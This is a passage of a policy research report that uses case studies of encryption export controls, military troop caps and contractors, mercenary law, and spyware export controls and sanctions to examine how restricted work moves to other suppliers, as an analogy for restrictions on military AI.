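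Foreign versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers had 40-bit encryption, which worried German banks that wanted to offer their services online. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold software that raised the encryption to 128 bits during banking sessions. The Commerce Department's advisers wrote in 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market.

Brokat won banks as customers with its encryption, then sold them other software for electronic commerce. Encryption brought in 10 percent or less of its revenue. The American rules already exempted products made solely for banking, but ordinary browsers did not qualify. The restriction on one feature therefore gave a foreign firm an opening in a much larger business. The browsers were still American, because Brokat's product worked on top of them.

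American companies also looked for ways to sell encryption from abroad. *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy*, a Wall Street Journal article by David Bank (May 1997), described a plan by the computer maker Sun Microsystems to license encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company formed by scientists from the former Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10 percent of Elvis+. Distributors in third countries would ship the software to foreign customers so that it never came under American jurisdiction. The head of RSA Data Security, a large American encryption supplier, predicted that Sun's competitors would do the same unless the government stopped it. The announcement shows that a large company thought the route worth taking, but not how much software Sun sold this way.

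Network Associates went further the next year with PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an email encryption program. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*, the company published PGP's source code, the program's human-readable text. The export rules allowed this because the First Amendment protects publication. The Swiss firm cnlab Software built a product from the code, and Network Associates' European subsidiary licensed the product and sold it abroad.

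Reinsch said he was disappointed and that his department was looking closely at the deal. He conceded that the company would not technically have broken the rules if it had supplied only published code, and that penalties against a foreign firm would be hard to enforce. The design and most of the work were American, and only the last step of development had moved to Switzerland, but this made little difference to a government trying to keep strong encryption off the foreign market.

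PGP had already spread without any company's help. Philip Zimmermann wrote it as a free program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and somebody else posted it on the internet, where people abroad could copy it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations but closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press published the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object.

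The National Research Council's committee explained that officials had worried about PGP, and not about every program that crossed the border, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security but 20 million might. The rules did not mention the number of users, so the government had to treat the first copy as a violation to prevent the rest.

Source code also led to constitutional challenges. The State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Critics mocked the distinction because terrorists could type in the code themselves. The committee saw some logic in it because typing the code took extra work and could introduce errors, and export controls generally work by putting several small obstacles in an adversary's way. A federal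 court dismissed Karn's suit in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code online. He won in a district court and, in May 1999, in a federal appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new export rules took effect before the rehearing and the court declared the case moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government could require a license to export source code.

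Companies could also respond to the controls less publicly. The National Research Council listed some options that appeared to be legal, such as selling a program without encryption to a foreign firm that would add it. A foreign company could also buy an American one that already had encryption products. The Commerce Department's advisers said that the controls were pushing many American firms into partnerships with foreign suppliers, which benefited companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. Hoffman and colleagues noted that some American firms, including Sun, had bought foreign expertise and left it abroad. In these cases, American companies helped fund the foreign industry they had complained about.

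Foreign firms also used the controls in their advertising. The British company JCP called American export software "crippled", and Estonia's Cybernetica promised long keys and no backdoors. These companies evidently expected the American rules to put customers off American products, though advertisements are poor evidence of sales.

### Weaker encryption at home and abroad

The same controls seem to have achieved much of what the government wanted. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau opposed the controls and both worked at Sun when they wrote *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). But they judged the controls "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography, both abroad and inside the United States, where no law limited it.

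They attribute the domestic effect to the economics of software. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Security works best when engineers build it in from the start, so strong security is hard to add later. A company could develop separate domestic and foreign versions, but the two had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. American customers did not care enough about security to make this worthwhile, so companies often sold everyone the weak version.

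Netscape made two versions of its browser. The version sold in US shops had encryption of up to 128 bits, while the one on the internet had weaker encryption because foreigners could download it. The National Research Council reported that most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that domestic users could replace, but the council's committee expected many of them to keep it.

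Uncertainty about the rules added to the effect. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of computer users, needed encryption mainly to verify logins, which the rules treated leniently, but most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code anyway to avoid trouble. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption products in the United States.

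This was partly intentional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration used export approval to influence what companies developed for both the domestic and foreign markets, knowing that most would not want to pay for two versions. The administration did not try to ban strong encryption at home, but its export controls reduced development for the domestic market, which they did not legally cover.

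The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography abroad. American firms accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and few foreign firms offered encryption inside general software such as word processors, so buyers who could not get it from an American supplier often went without. The Commerce Department similarly said in a 1996 press release, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*, that controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the market.

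The committee's judgement is somewhat more credible because it went against the committee's policy preference. Although the Defense and Commerce Departments funded the study and many members had worked in government, the committee recommended loosening the controls. It also warned against attributing all the slow growth in encryption use to the controls. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where they could legally buy any product, so customers' lack of interest was partly responsible. The committee could not determine how much each cause contributed.

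The export controls were still making internet users less safe 15 years after the government abandoned them. To qualify for easy export, software had to limit its public-key method for exchanging keys to 512 bits, which is weak because public-key ciphers need much longer keys than ciphers like DES. Web software included these "export-grade" settings, and many servers still accepted them after 2000. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone intercepting a connection could force it down to an export-grade setting and then break the key.

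### What moved and what was delayed

The leakage rate depended heavily on the type of product. It was probably high for dedicated security software, a small market in which foreign suppliers already existed and could expand. Reinsch reported that American firms faced competitors from Britain, Germany and Israel, and that local vendors often held much of their home markets. Leakage was probably low in the much larger market for general software, where American companies made almost all products with encryption and had few serious foreign rivals. A customer who wanted a different word processor with encryption, for example, had little choice.

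Product surveys exaggerate the share that moved abroad because they mostly record the smaller market, for dedicated encryption products. Many of the foreign products in the 1997 list existed mainly to encrypt files, telephone calls or network traffic. Very few competed with the browsers and office programs that would have brought encryption to people who had never thought of buying it.

Export controls could help the NSA by keeping encryption uncommon among ordinary people, even though they did not stop its most capable targets from getting strong encryption. Major powers built their own ciphers, and the National Research Council pointed out that hostile states were the least likely to respect an American licence. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. As Diffie and Landau explain, when few people use encryption, encrypted messages stand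 out and can be recorded. If everybody used even weak encryption, there would be too many to store.

The controls were less useful to the government where development did move abroad. American companies seeking licences showed officials how their products worked, sometimes including the source code, while foreign companies had no reason to do so. The National Research Council warned that if foreign suppliers gained a large share of the market, the United States might have less influence over encryption than under looser rules. Each sale lost to a foreign firm could therefore leave the NSA knowing less about the products in use.

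The United States tried to stop the leakage by getting other countries to adopt similar rules. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could still make its own decisions, and the agreement soon weakened. Reports about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting commercial communications, convinced many Europeans that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. The United States adopted similar rules for the same countries a month later.

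Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected the spread of encryption to reduce their ability to intercept communications in the long run, and that the controls were meant to delay this. For about eight years after the 1992 agreement, most general software that American companies could sell freely abroad had encryption that a well-equipped attacker could break. It is hard to say how much the controls delayed the use of stronger encryption, because demand for encryption grew mainly with online commerce in the second half of the 1990s, and many people might have waited until then even without the controls.

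## Government records: troop limits, mercenary laws and military contractors

The encryption surveys counted products because few companies recorded the sales they lost. Armies keep better records. The US Defense Department has counted its contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq since 2007, with one gap in the Iraq data, and generals have told Congress which jobs they moved from soldiers to private firms. These records cover the kind of displacement that many people fear with military AI, in which a government limits what its own forces do and then pays a company to do it.

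### Troop limits in Afghanistan and Iraq

A force management level, or troop cap, limits how many military personnel a government may deploy to a country or region. Peters (2021), in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*, notes that Congress used such limits in the 1980s for American forces in Europe and that the Obama administration used them to shrink the force in Afghanistan. In late 2016 the cap for Iraq and Syria was 5,262, and the cap for Afghanistan was due to fall from 9,800 to 8,448 in January 2017. These caps did not count contractors. Retired General Carter Ham told Congress that caps are properly used to show commanders how large a commitment civilian leaders intend and to stop a mission from growing without approval.

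In 2015 the Army sent the 101st Combat Aviation Brigade, a helicopter unit, to Afghanistan with just over 800 of its 2,800 soldiers and left most of its mechanics at home. In written testimony quoted by Federal News Network, Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum, a senior officer in the Army's training command, said that the few mechanics who went only helped to launch and recover aircraft, and that contractors did all the maintenance. In the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Aviation Readiness* (2017), he confirmed that the contractors cost more than the brigade's own mechanics would have and put the bill at around $100 million for the year.

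General John Nicholson, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told the Senate in February 2017 that a brigade from Fort Riley in Kansas had also left its mechanics behind because of the troop cap. According to Sisk (2017), he had to hire two contractors for each mechanic. The leakage rate was 100 percent measured by work, since contractors took over all the maintenance, and 200 percent measured by the number of people.

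A House subcommittee asked the Defense Department for the full cost of the substitution but had not received it by its December 2016 hearing. The hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Force Management Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan; Readiness and Strategic Considerations* (2017), includes an estimate by Jim Dubik, a retired lieutenant general who had telephoned friends in Army aviation. They told him that a brigade's aircraft needed 400 to 500 contract mechanics at about $100 million a year, which works out at $200,000 to $250,000 each. Dubik warned the members not to treat the numbers "as gospel". The government was also still paying the soldiers who stayed at home.

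The soldiers' skills suffered too. Mangum wrote that aviation brigades were missing their readiness targets, and that sergeants arriving for advanced training knew much less about managing maintenance than those of two or three years earlier. He worried about a future war in a place where contractors could not work. A government that limited its own AI development and bought from vendors instead could lose skills in the same way, and after a few years it might have nobody able to judge what it was buying.

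Dubik had only good experiences with the contractors who worked for him, but he found them inflexible. A commander can order a soldier who works as a cook to guard a convoy, while a contractor does only what the contract specifies. In 2008, changing a contract for developing the Iraqi police took eight months, and in the meantime the people on the job had the wrong skills.

The cap also made it harder to supervise contractors. The military usually gives that job to soldiers as a secondary duty, and those soldiers count towards the cap, so a tighter limit can mean more contractors and fewer people to watch them. Cary Russell of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified that supervision had been inadequate even with 100,000 troops in Afghanistan. Some supervising soldiers had too many contracts to check the work in person. One contractor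 put up a building outside a base, and the official in charge could not get out to inspect it.

### Other ways around a cap

Commanders used contractors to make up for a shortage of troops, but they also relied more on local forces, aircraft and special operations units, according to GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016). Each of these had drawbacks. The coalition fighting Islamic State had dropped more than 57,000 munitions since August 2014, and the defence secretary said the campaign was depleting American stocks of some weapons. Frequent deployments also strained the special operations units.

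Commanders could also bring in soldiers on "temporary duty", who did not count toward the cap. Representative Martha McSally, a former Air Force pilot, said whole units had gone to Helmand Province, a combat zone, on temporary duty. In August 2017 the Defense Department began including such troops in its total for Afghanistan. The published figure rose from 8,300 to 11,100 in one quarter, though some of the increase may have been new arrivals.

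### What headcounts can establish

The mechanics are clear evidence of substitution, but they don't show how much of the contracting in Afghanistan resulted from the caps. Schwartz (2010) explains in *Department of Defense Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* that the Department of Defense cut its own logistics and support staff after the Cold War and then depended on contractors for large operations. In March 2010, when the American force in Afghanistan was growing, the department had 112,092 contractors and 79,100 troops there. About 70 percent of the contractors were Afghans.

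When more troops arrived, the number of contractors should have fallen if they mainly replaced soldiers and risen if they mainly supported them. After President Obama ordered another 30,000 troops to Afghanistan, Schwartz estimated from contractors' past share of the workforce that the department would need 9,000 to 43,000 more contractors. A year later there were about 20,700 more troops and 21,800 fewer contractors.

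Changes in counting may explain much of the apparent replacement of contractors by soldiers. Between June and September 2010, the recorded number of contractors fell from 107,479 to 70,599, while the number of American contractors rose slightly. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq* quotes the department's admission that some of its offices counted day labourers and others did not. GAO considered the figures only a rough approximation and advised caution in using them to identify trends.

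The longer series, from tables compiled by the Congressional Research Service, is more informative.

| Afghanistan | US troops | Contractors | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 79,100 | 112,092 | 1.4 |
| March 2011 | 99,800 | 90,339 | 0.9 |
| March 2012 | 88,200 | 117,227 | 1.3 |
| March 2013 | 65,700 | 107,796 | 1.6 |
| March 2014 | 33,200 | 61,452 | 1.9 |
| March 2015 | 9,100 | 30,820 | 3.4 |
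| September 2016 | 9,800 | 25,197 | 2.6 |

Between March 2012 and September 2016, 78,400 troops left and the number of contractors fell by 92,000, so the department cannot have replaced most of the departing soldiers with contractors. Most contractors were probably there to support the troops. The number of contractors per soldier doubled over the same period. Contractors taking over some soldiers' jobs would raise this ratio, but so would bases needing a minimum staff however few soldiers lived on them. Peters found it difficult to say whether the higher ratio supported Nicholson's claim that he had to substitute contractors for soldiers.

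The helicopter mechanics are too few to show up in these totals. Even 500 of them would have been no more than 2 percent of the contractors in Afghanistan, and the total often changed by more than a thousand from one quarter to the next. Figures for particular jobs are more useful. In Iraq between June 2008 and March 2010, troop numbers fell by 37 percent and contractor numbers by 41 percent, but security contractor numbers rose by 26 percent. Private guards may have taken over some of the departing soldiers' duties, although some may have protected sites that soldiers never guarded.

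Figures from Iraq in 2017 hint at a similar pattern. The troop cap stayed at 5,262 from the end of 2016 until September 2017, while the number of contractors grew from 3,592 to 4,609. This is consistent with contractors replacing troops, but the battle for Mosul was under way for much of that time and would have increased the need for support anyway.

Headcounts can show that private suppliers were present, roughly how many people they employed, and whether complete replacement was possible, but not why the department hired them. The evidence about the mechanics is stronger because it is clear what the Army would have done without the cap. It had designed its brigades to deploy with their own mechanics, and Ham understood that it had left them behind mainly because of the cap. Officers generally want more freedom to set troop numbers, so they had a reason to stress the harm, but members of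 both parties also criticised the practice. Congress later directed the department to explain how it would avoid replacing soldiers with contractors where practicable.

Outsiders could no longer repeat the comparison after late 2017, when the department stopped publishing the number of troops in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It had not resumed by February 2021, though it kept publishing the number of contractors.

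### The legal definition of a mercenary

A troop cap limits the state that sets it, while mercenary law restricts people who fight for money and, in some cases, those who hire them. In practice, mercenary law covers very few people because treaties define mercenaries narrowly.

The definition comes from Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A mercenary is somebody who meets all of these conditions:

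- a recruiter engaged them specially to fight in an armed conflict;
- they take a direct part in the fighting;
- they do so essentially for private gain, and one side has promised them much more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank;
- they are neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls;
- they do not belong to the armed forces of a party;
- no outside state sent them on official duty as a member of its forces.

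Article 47 denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, so a state can prosecute them for fighting. It does not ban mercenaries, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that being one does not in itself violate the Geneva Conventions or their protocols.

A 1989 United Nations convention went further by making it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. It repeats most of the Article 47 conditions and adds a second definition for people hired to overthrow a government or break up a state. The convention came into force only in 2001. By January 2010, 32 states had joined, none of them a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

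A person must meet every condition to count as a mercenary, so avoiding one is enough to escape the definition. An American guard working in Iraq during the American occupation was a national of a party to the conflict, so could not be a mercenary. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that somebody fought essentially for money. In 1997 the British company Sandline agreed to fight rebels for the government of Papua New Guinea, and the contract named its employees "Special Constables", which would have made them part of the state's own forces.

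Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries for 16 years, blamed the weak law for the growth of private military and security companies. In his final report in 2003, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in part, he wrote that hundreds of these companies had appeared and were working on five continents. He also attributed their growth to army cuts in many countries, which left large numbers of trained soldiers looking for work.

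### South Africa and Executive Outcomes

South Africa passed a stricter law than the treaties required, partly because of Executive Outcomes, a company that the former special forces officer Eeben Barlow founded in 1989. The company recruited veterans of the apartheid-era army and fought rebels for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the mid-1990s. The Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 banned South Africans from fighting for private gain and required government approval for providing other military services to parties in foreign conflicts.

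Executive Outcomes closed at the end of 1998. It had already lost its contracts in Angola and Sierra Leone during peace negotiations, so the timing of its closure is only weak evidence that the law worked. The law may only have hastened the end of a business in decline.

Many of the people kept doing similar work. Some worked for security companies in Sierra Leone with links to Executive Outcomes, and after 2003 many South African veterans took jobs as guards in Iraq. In March 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer who had worked with Executive Outcomes, along with dozens of men, many of them South African veterans. They were on their way to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea. In 2015 Barlow led another company's contractors, who helped Nigeria's army fight the Islamist group Boko Haram.

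These cases show that employees keep their skills when their company closes, and that their next work can be more or less dangerous than their last. Executive Outcomes had worked openly for recognised governments. A guard in Iraq on an American contract had at least some official supervision, while Mann's group was planning a coup. The cases can't be used to estimate a leakage rate, because veterans who took ordinary jobs did not make the news.

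In 2006 the South African parliament passed a broader law covering security work and humanitarian aid in designated conflict zones, as well as South Africans serving in foreign armies. The government had still not brought it into force more than a decade later. Companies and recruits could also move to other countries. *Crime of Mercenarism*, a study of the offence, describes a lack of national and regional measures in Africa to control either individual mercenaries or military companies. By the leakage formula, a strict law in one country has little effect on the total if that country supplies only a small part of the world's soldiers for hire.

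### Regulation through the Montreux Document

In 2008 Switzerland and the Red Cross persuaded 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China and South Africa, to support the Montreux Document, which is meant to improve how governments hire military companies rather than stop them from doing so. The document restates the obligations that states already have under international law, without adding new ones, and recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it.

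The document sets out separate responsibilities for the state that hires a company, the state where it works and the state where it is based. This is a sensible response to relocation, because a company that moves its headquarters to a lenient country changes only the last of these, and the other two can still insist on the same standards. But all three may be lenient, and the document does not compel any of them to act.

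The US Defense Department's reforms are better evidence that a customer can control its contractors. After criticism of private guards' conduct in Iraq, the department set up offices to coordinate their movements and investigate their use of force. Schwartz reports that GAO and two other official bodies that had examined the department's contracting noted improvements. The offices had authority because the department was paying the companies, so they could not control companies working for other customers.

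*From Drones to Data*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers the international framework weak. Even companies working lawfully under state contracts have committed serious abuses, and accountability for them faded over time. RUSI says the Montreux Document and the industry's code of conduct were designed for physical security. Neither directly covers hacking, the sale of battlefield data, the training of AI models on that data, or AI-assisted targeting.

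### Companies that sell drones and data

According to RUSI, military companies have moved from supplying people to supplying whole systems, which can combine drones, electronic warfare, surveillance and data analysis. The companies also use AI to analyse video. Erik Prince, who founded the security company Blackwater, now runs Vectus Global, which sells drones, surveillance and logistics together. He reportedly sought partnerships with Ukrainian drone makers. Haiti's government hired him in 2025 to help fight criminal gangs.

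Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers, most of them private. Investors put $5.2 billion into European defence start-ups in 2024. Auterion is to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI "strike kits" under a Pentagon contract. RUSI notes that most such programmes depend on state funding or purchases, even though the companies have unusual freedom to test their products in combat.

These companies grew because of the war and the money available. RUSI does not describe any of them as taking over work that a law had forbidden an army to do, so they are weak evidence of displacement. They do show that private suppliers can expand quickly, which would raise the leakage rate if a government restricted its own military AI. A ministry refused by a large AI laboratory could also approach other companies.

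Work can also move back to the state. In June 2025 the Russian company Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, where it had fought for the military government. Africa Corps, a force under the Russian Defence Ministry, stayed and continued the work. A count of private companies alone would have shown this as a reduction.

Mercenary law would barely apply to a company that supplies AI. Article 47 covers individuals recruited to fight, and an engineer who trains a targeting model in an office abroad would probably not meet several of its conditions. A state could therefore ban its soldiers from developing such a model and buy one abroad without anyone becoming a mercenary. In 2026, lawyers were still debating whether contractors who do more than ordinary civilian work should count as civilians, combatants or something in between.

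Moving AI work to contractors could be hard to reverse if they own the data. A contractor that owns the drones and their recordings also has the data for training the next model. RUSI warns that this can make a private company indispensable to a military operation and blur who is in command. By contrast, the Army in Afghanistan kept its helicopters and still employed its mechanics, so it could send them back to work once the troop cap was lifted.

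## Company records: spyware vendors under export controls and sanctions

The US Army could tell which jobs its contractors had taken over because it was paying them. Nobody keeps equivalent records for commercial spyware, which private firms sell to dozens of governments, mostly in secret. Researchers reconstruct the trade from company registries, court files, leaked emails and export licences. Spyware is a useful comparison because, like an AI model, it is software that a small team can write in one country and sell from another.

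### What the vendors sell

Spyware gets into a phone or computer through software flaws, then lets the operator read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone. The best-known product, Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. An attack usually exploits several flaws in sequence, and vendors often buy some of them from outside researchers or brokers.

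The customers are mainly police forces and intelligence agencies. At least 80 countries have bought spyware from commercial vendors, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Fourteen of the EU's 27 members have bought it from NSO alone. Bromley and Maletta (2025) note in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that most states depend entirely on private suppliers for such tools and that even rich governments buy some. NSO says its product is for fighting terrorism and crime, but investigators keep finding spyware on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

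The leakage formula would predict a high leakage rate for spyware. Governments that want spyware but cannot make it have a low η, and σ should be high because a rival vendor needs skilled engineers more than factories.

### Controls since 2013

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added spyware to their export control list in 2013. The entry covers systems for generating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's defences to extract data or take control. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover the tools they use to test networks and report flaws. In 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, but not testing tools.

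As with encryption, each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides which exports to license. Israel, which has more spyware makers than any other country, is not a member but applies the Wassenaar list. Israel's Defense Exports Control Agency does not publish records of sales.

The European Union rewrote its export control rules in 2021. Member states can now require a licence for surveillance tools that are not on the control list if a buyer might use them for repression. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of a government notifying a company that it needed a licence under this power. The EU requires no licence to send spyware between member states.

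The United States went further by singling out companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the Entity List, along with a Russian and a Singaporean firm that supplied hacking tools. In July 2023 it added four companies in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary from the Intellexa group, which sells the spyware Predator. An executive order of March 2023 barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. In March and September 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on companies and people linked to Intellexa, including its founder Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence.

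The Entity List cuts a vendor off from American goods and software, the executive order removes a customer, and Treasury sanctions largely close off American finance. None of these measures stops a company in another country from developing spyware.

### How much the market grew

The Atlantic Council's 2024 study mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, active at some time between 1992 and 2023. The researchers started with the vendors that journalists and human rights groups had exposed most often, then used company registries and databases to trace their owners, suppliers and investors. They required at least two public sources for each entity. Only 49 of the entities were vendors, and 179 were individuals.

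Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, updated the data to the end of 2024 and reported 561 entities in 46 countries.

| Type of entity | 2024 edition | Added in 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 49 | 4 |
| Suppliers | 20 | 10 |
| Subsidiaries | 36 | 7 |
| Holding companies | 32 | 2 |
| Partners, including resellers | 24 | 18 |
| Investors | 95 | 34 |
| Individuals | 179 | 55 |
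| Total | 435 | 130 |

The total rose by 29 percent, but most of the increase came from better searching. Only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024. The other 87 already existed, but the researchers had not known of them or of their link to spyware. These older entities included ten companies that had resold Pegasus in Mexico, where resellers had operated since at least 2011. Without the 87, the dataset would have grown by about 10 percent.

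Even that figure probably overstates the industry's growth, because the researchers recorded a company as active in 2024 if they found no evidence either that it was active or that it had closed. A vendor that quietly stopped work would still be counted as active.

About half of the 43 new entities were American investors. Graham and colleagues describe 20 of these as "established in 2024", which seems to mean that they first invested in spyware that year, since some were existing firms. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, making the United States the largest source of investors. The number of investors is a poor guide to how much money each one provided. But the growth in American investors is harder to attribute to better searching than the growth in resellers, because the researchers dated the new investments to a single year.

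The market's revenue would measure displacement better, but nobody knows it. The Atlantic Council traced the widely repeated estimate of $12 billion a year to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source. Without sales figures, a researcher can show that vendors survived a restriction but cannot calculate what share of the lost sales went elsewhere.

### New names, subsidiaries and founders

Candiru, founded in Israel in 2014, was later renamed DF Associates, Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and finally Saito Tech, without changing its corporate structure. The Indian company Appin Technology, whose group is described as a "hack for hire" business in Techdirt's *entity list* coverage, became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms. Name changes can mislead an investor or official who checks only a company's current name. Seven of the 49 vendors changed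 their name, compared with 11 of the 32 holding companies, so the practice is less common among vendors than these examples suggest.

Candiru changed its name between 2016 and 2020, before the United States listed it, so the changes cannot have been a response to the listing. The Commerce Department also included the company's earlier names on its list. A new name makes a company harder to recognise but does not move any work, and neither did the shell company that bought chips for Huawei.

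Subsidiaries can change which export rules apply. Two former NSO employees and a former military official founded QuaDream in Israel in 2016, and the next year it set up InReach in Cyprus. QuaDream later said in a court filing that InReach existed only to promote its products within the EU. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), in *Mythical Beasts*, say the purpose was to bypass the EU's export rules. A Cypriot company could supply other EU governments without an EU export licence, because the rules do not cover sales between member states.

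This is jurisdiction hopping, or setting up companies in another country to escape the first country's rules, but here the move was into a heavily regulated market. A vendor may want an EU address because its customers are there.

NSO has subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, both EU members. In 2019 its owner at the time, the private equity firm Novalpina, said both countries had granted NSO export licences, but both governments denied it. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without published licence records.

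Spyware founders also tend to be involved in more than one company, averaging 2.2 each in the Atlantic Council's data. Besides QuaDream, former NSO employees founded Interionet, which makes software for breaking into internet routers, and a former Appin employee registered the Indian firm BellTroX. Like the South African veterans of Executive Outcomes, they could still use their skills without their former employer. But these firms are weak evidence that restrictions created new vendors, because BellTroX dates from 2013 and Interionet from 2015, and people in technology often leave one company to start another.

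### Vendors that lost a licence or moved

The clearest reported case of a company moving work because of a rule is FinFisher, the maker of the spyware FinSpy. After the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added intrusion software to their control list, FinFisher reportedly moved its work on such software to offices in countries outside the arrangement. Bromley and Maletta add that other companies in the same field complied and stayed where they were. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being under export controls, such as more political and economic support from its government.

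Hacking Team stayed in Italy and declined. A leak exposed its internal files in 2015, and the Italian authorities revoked its general export licence in 2016. An investor based in Switzerland bought the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. According to press reports, it was struggling by the next year. It is hard to say whether the leak or the loss of the licence did more damage, because they happened so close together.

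Bad publicity alone has ruined vendors. After Google identified the Israeli firm Equus Technologies in 2017 as the maker of a spyware program, customers left and shareholders reduced their stakes. QuaDream reportedly began shutting down in April 2023, days after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published an analysis of its software, although it was still on the Israeli register in 2024. Neither company was on the Entity List, so a study of only listed firms would attribute to sanctions some closures that bad publicity alone could have caused.

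### Resellers and returning buyers

A customer that loses one supplier can find another through an intermediary. Roberts and colleagues, who interviewed people in the trade, including some intermediaries, distinguish two main kinds. Brokers mostly buy and sell single components, such as a flaw in a phone's software. Resellers take a finished product, add training or technical support, and sell the package under their own contracts.

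In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and NSO's involvement. Elsewhere, resellers give vendors a legal route to sales they could not make directly. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa through a chain of two companies, the second a Swiss firm operating from the British Virgin Islands.

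Bangladesh had also been a customer of Hacking Team. From about 2012, the Italian company RCS Lab helped sell Hacking Team's products to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Bangladesh's later purchases suggest that a determined buyer can keep finding suppliers as vendors enter and leave the market. They do not prove that Italy's revocation of the licence led Bangladesh to replace Hacking Team's spyware, since the 2018 purchase may have been a different kind of tool that Bangladesh would have bought anyway.

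RCS Lab went from reselling spyware to making it. In 2022 security researchers identified it as the developer of Hermit, a spyware program. Restrictions that push sales through intermediaries could help them become developers sooner, because they get to know the customers and the product.

Roberts and colleagues found that brokers and resellers also raise the cost of spyware and limit the range of products. This narrows the market, although new routes widen it.

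### Licences granted and refused

Export licences are the nearest thing to official sales records. Bromley and Maletta compiled the EU's figures.

| Year | Licences for intrusion software | Refusals for all surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

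The rules sometimes stop sales. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown, EU governments refused 13 exports of intrusion software, nearly half of the requests if the 16 licences for that year were all approvals. For equipment that intercepts mobile phone signals, they refused 20 and licensed 168.

Licences for intrusion software fell by two-thirds between 2016 and 2019. Vendors leaving, stricter officials or weaker demand could equally explain the fall. Some of the licences may cover network-testing tools rather than spyware, and a single licence can cover one sale or many. Only 14 member states supplied figures for 2022. The records also don't cover whether, after a refusal, the customer bought from a vendor in another country or gave up.

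In August 2025, SIPRI found 43 companies making spyware in 18 countries, with 25 of the companies in Israel, Italy and India. Forty-one were in countries that apply the Wassenaar list, and the other two were in China. A vendor that moves to escape the list altogether therefore has few established centres of the industry to choose from.

A spyware vendor can look for a government that will license its exports. The Greek government admitted licensing Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. A European Parliament committee found that Greece had also facilitated an export of Predator that reached the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia accused of war crimes. When countries share a control list but make their own licensing decisions, the unrestricted developers in the formula include every vendor whose government is lenient.

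### What the American measures achieved

NSO's finances worsened after the United States listed it. In January 2021 it was reportedly considering going public at a valuation of $2 billion. By November 2022, a year after the US listing, Bloomberg was reporting on "drastic measures" NSO was taking to survive. Bromley and Maletta write that American controls and sanctions are widely credited with a significant effect on the companies they target.

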